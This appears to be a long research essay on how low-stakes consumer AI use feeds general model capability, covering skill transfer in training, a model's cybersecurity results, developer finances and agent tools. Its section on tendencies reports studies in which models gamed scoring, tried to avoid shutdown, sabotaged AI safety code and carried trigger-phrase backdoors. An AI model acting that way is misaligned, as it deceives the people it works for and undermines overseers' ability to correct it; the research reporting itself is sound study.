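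Transfer also depended on difficulty. Scores on school-level mathematics and simple programming improved readily with training in other domains, while scores on competition problems improved much less. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mainly hard ones. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but scores on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training a model mainly on hard problems in one field can therefore make it worse at easy tasks in another. Training on a mix of all six domains avoided most of this loss, and the resulting model matched or beat the specialist models on their own subjects.

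### From puzzles and office work to software

Question-and-answer tests don't reveal much about agents, which may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a small open model on one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid without getting them stuck.

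Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than the household environment did, even though household and laboratory tasks both involve opening containers and moving objects. The researchers attribute this to the puzzle requiring the model to pick out what matters from a lot of information and to plan many moves ahead. When they added irrelevant details to the descriptions in other environments, performance elsewhere improved, which supports the first part of the explanation. The evidence for the second part is a correlation across only four environments.

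In the study's preliminary experiments, scores in unseen environments fell as training went on, while scores in the training environment rose. Much of the study is therefore about limiting that drop, and Sokoban's advantage is partly that training on it caused a smaller one. Even so, the experiment shows that a harmless subject can be good training for a more serious one, and that how similar the two are is a poor guide to how much skill will carry over.

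The clearest example of skill crossing between occupations comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

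The researchers compared the model's behaviour before and after training. In one office task, it had to choose university courses at second-year level. The original model noted the rule and rejected a first-year statistics course, but later added it while fixing an overcrowded semester. The trained model followed the rule. In a software task, the original model made a correct change and then undid it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model identified the test as outdated. Across all 731 software tasks, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% before training, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

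These figures suggest that the model learned to keep track of a goal and check its work. But Surge trained only one model once, and did not compare the result with training on an equal amount of software work. The two fields were also closer than "office work" implies, because the model practised with terminals and command-line tools. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same training run, lists these tools. It also reports a smaller gain, from 44.9% to 47.7%, on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and slight losses on two parts of a test of how well models call software functions.

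A later Surge study looked at transfer within programming. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a much larger open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. For tasks in existing software projects, the reward was

R = 1[all old tests pass] × (new checks passed ÷ all new checks)

where the first factor is 1 if the program still does everything it did before and 0 otherwise. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new requirements earns 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks a single old function earns nothing.

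The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent may work for hours to build a complete system, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one, although the training contained nothing that long.

The original model's failures help explain why training on 1,700 tasks had such a large effect. On one benchmark, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model usually had the skill to do the work but missed a requirement or tested only the cases its code already handled. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned "a way of finishing work" and gained little new knowledge. They base this partly on attempts they selected because the trained model had succeeded where the original had failed.

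In other studies of tool use, training in one domain sometimes improved performance in others and sometimes reduced it. In *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), reinforcement learning on film-related software tools improved a small model's results in all 20 other categories tested. Supervised fine-tuning on software projects in *Terminal-Universe* (2026) raised a model's average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 50.0%, so that method does not always harm other skills. *OpenVisTool* (2026) covers models that use tools to examine images. Practice with computer screens improved their visual search by 14.1 points, but practice with visual search cut their score at turning web pages into code from 42.0 to 21.6. The model had learned to zoom in repeatedly on small regions, but turning a web page into code requires seeing the whole page.

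### Did coding make Mythos Preview good at computer security?

Programming and computer security are the most important real case, because the knowledge needed to repair a software flaw overlaps with the knowledge needed to exploit it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

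Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained these capabilities. The blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying they emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, improving an everyday commercial skill also improved a high-stakes one without anyone having to aim for it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty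 for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

The institute tested a newer version in May. That version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

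Anthropic's own tests show an even larger jump in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real flaws that developers have since repaired. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them and Opus 4.6 on 15.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to compare Mythos Preview with the earlier trend. It estimates that the model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, and Epoch AI considers the size of the advance in finding unknown flaws unclear. Companies using the model reported many more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models were already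 good at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw.

Anthropic may instead have trained the model directly on security tasks, which would also explain the jump. Security suits reinforcement learning very well because there is a vast supply of open software to practise on, and checking automatically whether an attack on a test system worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the isolated computers and automatic scoring it uses for coding agents, so adding security exercises would have been a small step. Sharp gains in a single skill, such as competition mathematics or programming, have also tended to follow targeted training. By this account, Mythos Preview improved most in security, substantially in software engineering, and less in most other fields.

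This is an inference from published results, made without inside knowledge of the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model offers little to check it against, describing the training data only as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It does show broad progress. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, the company's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the timeline is split. Anthropic attributes this to advances by human researchers, which it keeps confidential and which could have involved better training of any kind.

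The size of the jump in security doesn't answer the question either, because a modest general improvement can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model completes each one independently with probability p. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p³², which rises from 19% to 52% when p rises from 0.95 to 0.98. Real steps are not independent, but Surge's coding model shows the same pattern, since many of its failed attempts were nearly complete.

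Anthropic's wording, that it did not explicitly train these capabilities, also leaves room for some incidental security training. Ordinary coding data includes repairs to security flaws, and a model trained on those repairs has had some security training even if its developer didn't intend it. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes a stronger claim, reporting that the company "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks".

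The best evidence would come from training two models identically, except that one gets no security exercises. If that model performed nearly as well on security tasks, the skill came mostly from transfer. An easier test would use the copies of the model that Anthropic saved during training. If Anthropic's account is right, security scores should rise together with coding scores, whereas direct training would produce a separate jump when the security exercises began. An outside auditor could also inspect the list of training tasks. Researchers without access to Anthropic could train an open model on coding alone and measure its security skills. Surge has come close to this, since Terminal-Bench includes security tasks, but Surge published only the overall scores.

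The controlled studies make Anthropic's account plausible, but none has yet demonstrated transfer on this scale. Both explanations may be partly right. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A model that programs well would succeed at security exercises often enough to learn from them. In that case, coding skill alone would not have been enough, but it would have made the security training much easier.

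### Tendencies transfer as well

Training also shapes a model's inclinations, which can spread further than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied it with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

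On eight questions selected for this purpose, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o did so 0% of the time. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the modified model's rate was about 6%.

Two comparisons help identify the cause. A model trained on secure code showed no such change, so coding practice itself was not responsible. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests saying it was for a computer security class. That model stayed almost entirely normal, so the flawed code alone was not enough either. The effect depended on whether supplying the code amounted to deceiving someone. One possible explanation is that training most easily makes covert sabotage more likely by strengthening a general tendency towards malice,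 which then appears in other conversations.

The effect varied a great deal between models. An open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only about 5% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. The researchers could also tie the behaviour to a trigger phrase, so a developer who tested the model without the phrase would have missed the problem.

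Later experiments produced the effect more reliably and with other material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations for dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active in misaligned models. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

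All these researchers chose training data that was bad throughout, unlike ordinary consumer data. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) came closer to everyday use in *School of Reward Hacks*. They trained models on about a thousand low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, in which the assistant exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job well. The examples were harmless, but after training on them GPT-4.1 exploited scoring in new settings, and it sometimes produced fantasies about dictatorship or tried to avoid being shut down.

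The same thing can happen when a model discovers loopholes through reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly on other tasks. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent.

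The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although the model still cheated. As with the computer security class, the model generalised from what the act meant in context. The researchers had deliberately told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. Composer's invalid tool calls show that a model can find loopholes in a commercial product without such help. Cursor has not reported whether this affected the model's behaviour outside coding.

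### What this means for a model trained on harmless tasks

A developer cannot infer a model's abilities from the subjects it practised in post-training. A general-purpose model has already learned a great deal about medicine, chemistry and computer security in pre-training, and practice on spreadsheets or puzzles may teach it to use that knowledge more reliably. Leaving dangerous subjects out of post-training would therefore not be enough to prevent the model from having those skills, which is one reason some developers try to build narrow models from the start.

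The kind of task a model trains on probably matters more than the subject. Training on ordinary chat data barely changed knowledge scores in Kleine Buening's experiments, whereas training on long tasks with checkable results improved agents in several fields. A consumer product that books trips or edits software is therefore more likely to produce transferable skill than one that makes conversation, even if mistakes do equally little harm in both.

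These results don't show that such a model is fit for high-stakes work. Transfer was weakest on hard problems and on material the model had rarely seen, both of which are common in hospitals. A purchaser needs to test the model on the tasks it will be used for, and to test its conduct as well as its skill, because a model that learned from many trivial tasks to do whatever passes the check may do the same with a patient's record.

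## How much of the cost of general models do consumers pay?

Consumer products bring in money as well as data and feedback, and training a leading model takes a great deal of money. Some of it comes directly from subscribers and from advertisers who pay to reach people who don't subscribe. Popular products also attract investors, who may finance a developer for years before it makes a profit. Google and Meta can also spend profits from their older consumer businesses, mainly search and social media advertising, on AI.

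Direct revenue is the easiest of these to measure, but it can understate how much a developer's funding depends on consumers. Even if consumers' payments cover little of the developer's costs, those consumers may be the reason investors cover the rest.

### OpenAI's costs in 2025

The most detailed figures for OpenAI come from leaked audited accounts. Zitron published them in an independent newsletter article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. The table gives the main items in billions of dollars.

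| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (delivering the service) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was even larger, at $38.5 billion, but mainly because certain financial instruments changed in value in the year it became a for-profit company. Those changes in value were not spending on models.

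To work out what consumers contributed, we also need their share of revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told shareholders in August 2026 that "we entered the year at 60-40", meaning 60% from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. If the same split held throughout 2025, then

0.60 × $13.07 billion = $7.84 billion

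$7.84 billion ÷ $34.0 billion = 23%

If revenue split between consumers and businesses as it did at the start of 2026, consumers would have covered a little under a quarter of OpenAI's costs in 2025. But the consumer share was probably higher before 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying* reports that Friar told Bloomberg in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions made up roughly 75% of the business. At that share, consumers would have paid $9.8 billion in 2025, or 29% of costs. They would have covered less than a quarter only if they supplied less than about 65% of that year's revenue. For 2024, a 75% share of revenue would have covered 22% of costs.

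Consumers' share is higher if the calculation excludes costs that should not recur. Without those costs, the Financial Times put the 2025 loss closer to $8 billion, according to Gizmodo. This would imply regular costs of about $21 billion, of which consumers would have covered 37% at the 60-40 split.

All these percentages count subscription income before subtracting what OpenAI spent on delivering the service and finding customers. In 2025, its cost of revenue and marketing together came to $13.2 billion, slightly more than it received from consumers and businesses combined. In 2024, these costs were $3.76 billion and revenue was $3.70 billion. If these costs are subtracted first, nothing was left for research in either year, so investors paid for all of it.

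The stricter calculation is probably too harsh, since OpenAI could have cut its marketing and some of the service costs came from free ChatGPT users. The estimated $7.8 billion in consumer revenue was also about three quarters of the $10.6 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development in 2025. Zitron believes that payment was mostly for training models. Still, consumers didn't pay for most of the cost under any reasonable way of dividing it.

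### Business revenue overtakes consumer revenue

Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that for three years OpenAI earned most of its revenue from people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. In August 2026, Friar told shareholders that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers. She had earlier expected business revenue to match consumer revenue only at the end of the year.

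凤凰网's Chinese-language article *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) cites an August 14 CNBC report as the original source. The article says that OpenAI's consumer revenue grew by 20% in July alone, whereas TNW gives 20% as the growth in total revenue. If the Chinese article is right, business revenue overtook consumer revenue even though consumer revenue was growing very fast.

Later figures fit this pattern. OpenAI's business revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and the company added more consumer revenue in those three months than in all of 2025, as Mills reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The $70 billion total was too high to compare with earlier figures, and Mills corrected it to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, so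 it measures a company's current pace more than what it has earned.

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who don't subscribe. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in money at a rate of almost $1 billion a year. Friar later put the annual rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

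Advertising is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users of its products in August, so even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue would be at most $3 per user, compared with $240 a year from a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan. Unless advertisers pay far more per user, advertising will remain a small part of OpenAI's revenue, which the company expects to reach about $35 billion in 2026.

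### What investors paid for

OpenAI has raised about $178 billion, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra. This is more than ten times its combined revenue for 2024 and 2025. So if consumers contributed decisively to OpenAI's models, they probably did so by attracting investors.

The timing of OpenAI's growth supports this. Sacra puts the company's annualised revenue at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and the figure rose to $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users and that investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Friar argued in January 2026 that as people turn AI from a novelty into a habit, their use becomes more predictable, and that this "supports long-term investment" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue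 Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*).

Nobody knows how much of the $178 billion investors would have withheld if ChatGPT had had a tenth as many users, because they were also buying a share in the models, the research staff and future sales to businesses. Some had other reasons to invest. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. An investor that is also a supplier gets some of its money back as sales, so it may be willing to finance a developer that has few consumers.

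### Anthropic, a leading developer with few consumers

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether a developer needs a mass-market product. Its models are among the most capable in the world, but Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, says in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

Anthropic made its finances public on October 26, 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

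How much of this comes from businesses depends on which customers are counted as businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the share at 80% in June. In the prospectus, customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. According to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the large customers include some "prosumers", so not all of the 74% comes from businesses. But many of the smaller customers may be small firms.

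Anthropic also divides its revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, charges based on usage brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion. Suppose consumers had bought every subscription, although businesses bought some of them. They would then have covered 20% of Anthropic's operating costs, which were about $34.5 billion. (Individuals can also pay for extra usage, so this is a rough estimate and not a strict upper limit.)

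That is close to the 23% for OpenAI, but different people paid the rest. OpenAI's operating loss equalled 62% of its costs in 2025, and Anthropic's equalled about 4% in the first nine months of 2026. Usage charges alone more than covered Anthropic's $18.8 billion bill for computing and infrastructure.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic also passed OpenAI in total sales in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time. Mills explains that the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such cloud marketplaces. But Anthropic's sales were about $11.6 billion and OpenAI's about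 $6.7 billion. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic would have fallen behind only if the cloud companies had kept more than four fifths of the revenue from their Claude sales.

Investors backed Anthropic long before it had this revenue. It raised $124 million in 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. Two rounds, in February and May 2026, brought in $95 billion of the total raised.

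Most of the spending is still to come. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives a similar total of $637 billion. The broader count in the November amendment, which includes short-term commitments and leases that have yet to begin, is about $895 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

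A consumer business could hardly cover costs on that scale. To pay $69.8 billion from subscriptions at $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 290 million subscribers for a full year, even if it cost nothing to serve them. OpenAI, whose product is far more popular, forecast 122 million subscribers for 2026, many of them on a plan that costs only $8 a month.

Anthropic's example shows that a developer can build leading models without many consumers of its own, but not that the industry could have done so without any. Anthropic's largest funding rounds came after ChatGPT had demonstrated how many people wanted such a product, which may have made investors more willing to back a rival. Some of Anthropic's backers also have large consumer businesses. Amazon invested $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and Google is both an investor and one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing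 power. Amazon earns much of its profit from cloud services, so its investment can't be attributed solely to shoppers' spending. Google's profits come largely from advertising.

### Search and social media advertising

Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, without chatbot subscriptions. The table compares 2025 advertising revenue with capital spending, which is money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The figures come from the companies' annual results and are rounded to the nearest billion dollars.

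| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue, 2025 | 295 | 196 |
| Cash from operations, 2025 | 165 | 116 |
| Capital spending, 2025 | 91 | 72 |
| Capital spending planned for 2026, as of early 2026 | 175–185 | 115–135 |

Capital spending equalled 31% of advertising revenue at Alphabet and 37% at Meta. Cash from operations is a better guide than advertising revenue to what they could afford, because it is what remains after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. In 2025, both companies' cash from operations far exceeded their capital spending. But their planned capital spending for 2026 was about equal to their 2025 cash from operations or larger, so even these companies were close to needing faster growth or outside money.

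Data centres run search, video and social media as well as general models, so not all capital spending goes to the models. Alphabet's data centres also serve paying cloud customers. Meta's link to consumers is more direct, because about 98% of its revenue comes from advertising. Meta didn't depend on selling access to its Llama models, so it could give away their weights, including those of the model Jin and colleagues trained on user feedback.

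About six weeks of Google's 2025 advertising revenue would have covered OpenAI's costs for the whole year. Advertising also paid for research long before companies could sell chatbots. In 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, advertising brought in about 86% of Alphabet's revenue.

### How video games paid for the chips

Consumers had already financed AI hardware by accident. A graphics card draws a video game by doing simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at the same time, and neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia, the leading maker of these cards, released software called CUDA in 2007 that let programmers use the cards for other calculations.

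In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Training took five to six days. In a competition that allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The result persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks and the cards that ran them.

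Gamers paid for years of chip design, and they bought so many graphics cards that the price, about $500 new, was one a university group could afford. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2016, gaming brought in $2.8 billion of its $5.0 billion revenue, and data centres $0.3 billion. Data centres overtook gaming in the year to January 2023, with $15.0 billion against $9.1 billion. In the year to January 2026, they brought in about $194 billion and gaming about $16 billion. Nvidia now designs its most important chips for AI companies.

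Researchers had an alternative to gaming cards in 2012. That year a team at Google trained a large image network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, which few universities could have afforded. Without the cards, neural networks would probably still have advanced, but more slowly and in fewer places.

### When consumer money mattered most

Consumer money had its greatest effect while businesses were still buying little AI. Before 2022, gamers and advertisers supported the chips and much of the research, mostly unknowingly. From the launch of ChatGPT until about the end of 2025, subscriptions supplied most of OpenAI's revenue, and user growth gave investors a reason to cover the much larger share of costs that revenue did not. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to raise money based on a business that earned $200 million a year.

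By 2026 a company no longer needed consumer subscriptions to be a leading developer. Anthropic could pay nearly all its operating costs from revenue that came mostly from large customers, and OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Google and Meta still depend on consumers, but more on those who use search and social media than on those who pay for a chatbot.

Without consumers, it seems likely that today's models would still have arrived, but some years later. Governments, cloud companies or wealthy individuals might have paid instead, as Tallinn did for Anthropic at a small scale. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long the delay would have been.

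Low-stakes use may still fund most of the development of general models, even as revenue shifts from consumers to businesses. Much of the revenue from businesses probably comes from drafting, searching and coding where mistakes do little harm. For example, a company's programmer who discards a bad suggestion loses no more than a hobbyist does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports revenue by the stakes of the work, so the exact share is unknown.

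## How did chatbots gain the ability to act, and what did that change?

Tools let an existing model do things it could previously only describe, whereas data, feedback and money can make a model more capable only if someone trains it.

### How a model books a table

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer adds a list of tools to its instructions, with each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. When a tool would help, the model writes a structured request instead of an ordinary sentence. If a user wants a table for Friday, the request might look like this:

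```
{"tool": "check_tables", "restaurant": "Da Marco",
 "date": "2026-12-11", "time": "19:30", "people": 4}
```

Ordinary software outside the model reads the request, checks it against the user's permissions and queries the restaurant's booking service. It then adds the service's reply to the text the model is working from, perhaps that the restaurant is full at 19:30 but has a table at 20:15. The model then writes another request or a final answer. An agent repeats this loop, sometimes hundreds of times.

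Many websites offer no such service for software, so some agents use the screen instead. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with where to click or what to type, and the software performs that action and takes a new screenshot. This method, known as computer use, is slower but works with almost any program a person can operate.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book dinner near the office after Friday's last meeting and tell three colleagues. Each step needs a permission that allows more than the step requires.

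| Step | Permission | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Find out when the last meeting ends | Read the calendar | Seeing medical appointments |
| Look for free tables | Open web pages | Reading pages with false or malicious text |
| Fill in the booking form | Type and click in a browser | Submitting other forms |
| Log in to the booking site | Use the user's account | Cancelling other bookings |
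| Pay a $40 deposit | Use a payment card | Buying other things |
| Tell the colleagues | Send email in the user's name | Writing to anyone about anything |

If the agent does only what the user asked, its worst mistake spoils an evening, but the mistakes in the right-hand column are much worse. Developers can narrow some of these permissions. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in July 2025, connections to apps such as Gmail only let it read information, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). To let the agent act on those apps' websites, the user had to log in separately through its browser.

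### From plugins to personal agents

Tool use began in research. By the end of 2021, OpenAI had trained an experimental model to search the web with text commands. The table shows how the main features then reached the public.

| Date | Feature | First users | Later reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Some developers and ChatGPT subscribers | The idea of connecting a chatbot to outside apps |
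| June 2023 | Function calling | Developers | A common way for models to call tools |
| October 2024 | Computer use | Developers | Agents that work in a user's browser |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | Developers and users of Claude's desktop app | Connections that rival companies' agents share |
| January 2025 | Operator | US consumers paying $200 a month | The browser in ChatGPT agent |
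| February 2025 | Claude Code | Developers | A toolkit for building other agents |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Consumers and small teams | Access for large companies and universities |

The first plugins connected ChatGPT to consumer services such as Instacart for groceries, OpenTable for restaurants and Expedia for travel, and to workplace tools such as Slack. Function calling, the structured request described above, let developers do the same in their own software. OpenAI said when it released function calling that it had learned much from the plugin trial about using tools safely. OpenAI closed plugins in 2024.

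Anthropic said it taught Claude to use a computer by training it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others. This is another example of transfer from harmless tasks, though the training tasks came from Anthropic rather than from consumers.

The Model Context Protocol, also from Anthropic, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Linking five assistants to 20 apps could take 100 separate connections without a standard, but only 25 implementations with one, because each assistant and each app needs to support it only once. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, so a company that uses it to connect its calendar to one developer's agent has done most of the work of connecting the calendar to other developers' agents.

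Operator could use websites in its own browser. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that it had trouble with calendars and slideshows at first, and that OpenAI said early users' feedback would be vital to improving it. Six months later, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a feature that searches and summarises many sources, and added a terminal for typing commands to a computer. The company explained that many requests people had given Operator were better suited to deep research. Everyday use therefore influenced the design of the next product, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on data from that use.

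In 2026 OpenAI offered some agents to organisations first. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents that run on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and carry out a team's tasks across several systems. They were first available on business and education plans. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Work in July. One early customer, the software company Zapier, used it to search customer records and email for missed sales, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

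Personal agents for consumers arrived that September. Meta's Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada about a month and a half after its launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI announced Dots on September 29 in *Introducing dots*, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* presents it as a direct competitor to Muse. The longer Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps through what OpenAI again calls plugins.

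OpenAI first offered Dots on ChatGPT's more expensive plans. From November 18, it also switched them on by default for eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers whose administrators had not opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Subscribers on the $20 plan got them on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Some healthcare organisations therefore had access to Dots two weeks before most paying consumers did.

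### Did consumers come first?

Of the seven features in the table, only Operator went to consumers alone. Developers were the first to get function calling, computer use and Claude Code, and the other three had a mixed audience.

Companies seem to have released the underlying techniques to developers, who could test them and fix what broke, and released the finished web agents to consumers. Their business models also mattered, since OpenAI relied mainly on subscribers at the time and Anthropic mainly on businesses.

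Chatbots that could act usually started with low-stakes tasks, though their first customers were less consistently consumers. The early examples were ordering groceries, booking restaurant tables and using a calculator. Claude Code is a partial exception because programmers could use it on important systems from the start.

Developers wanted tools for their own software and would probably have got them without a popular chatbot, so consumers seem to have contributed less to inventing these interfaces than to funding the models. But consumers helped make agents familiar and gave app makers a reason to build connections.

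The use of Operator and Dots may also have improved their models, as it did with Cursor's Composer. But OpenAI has not published a comparable before-and-after test, so the third of the four links remains unproven for these two products.

### Why the same tools serve serious work

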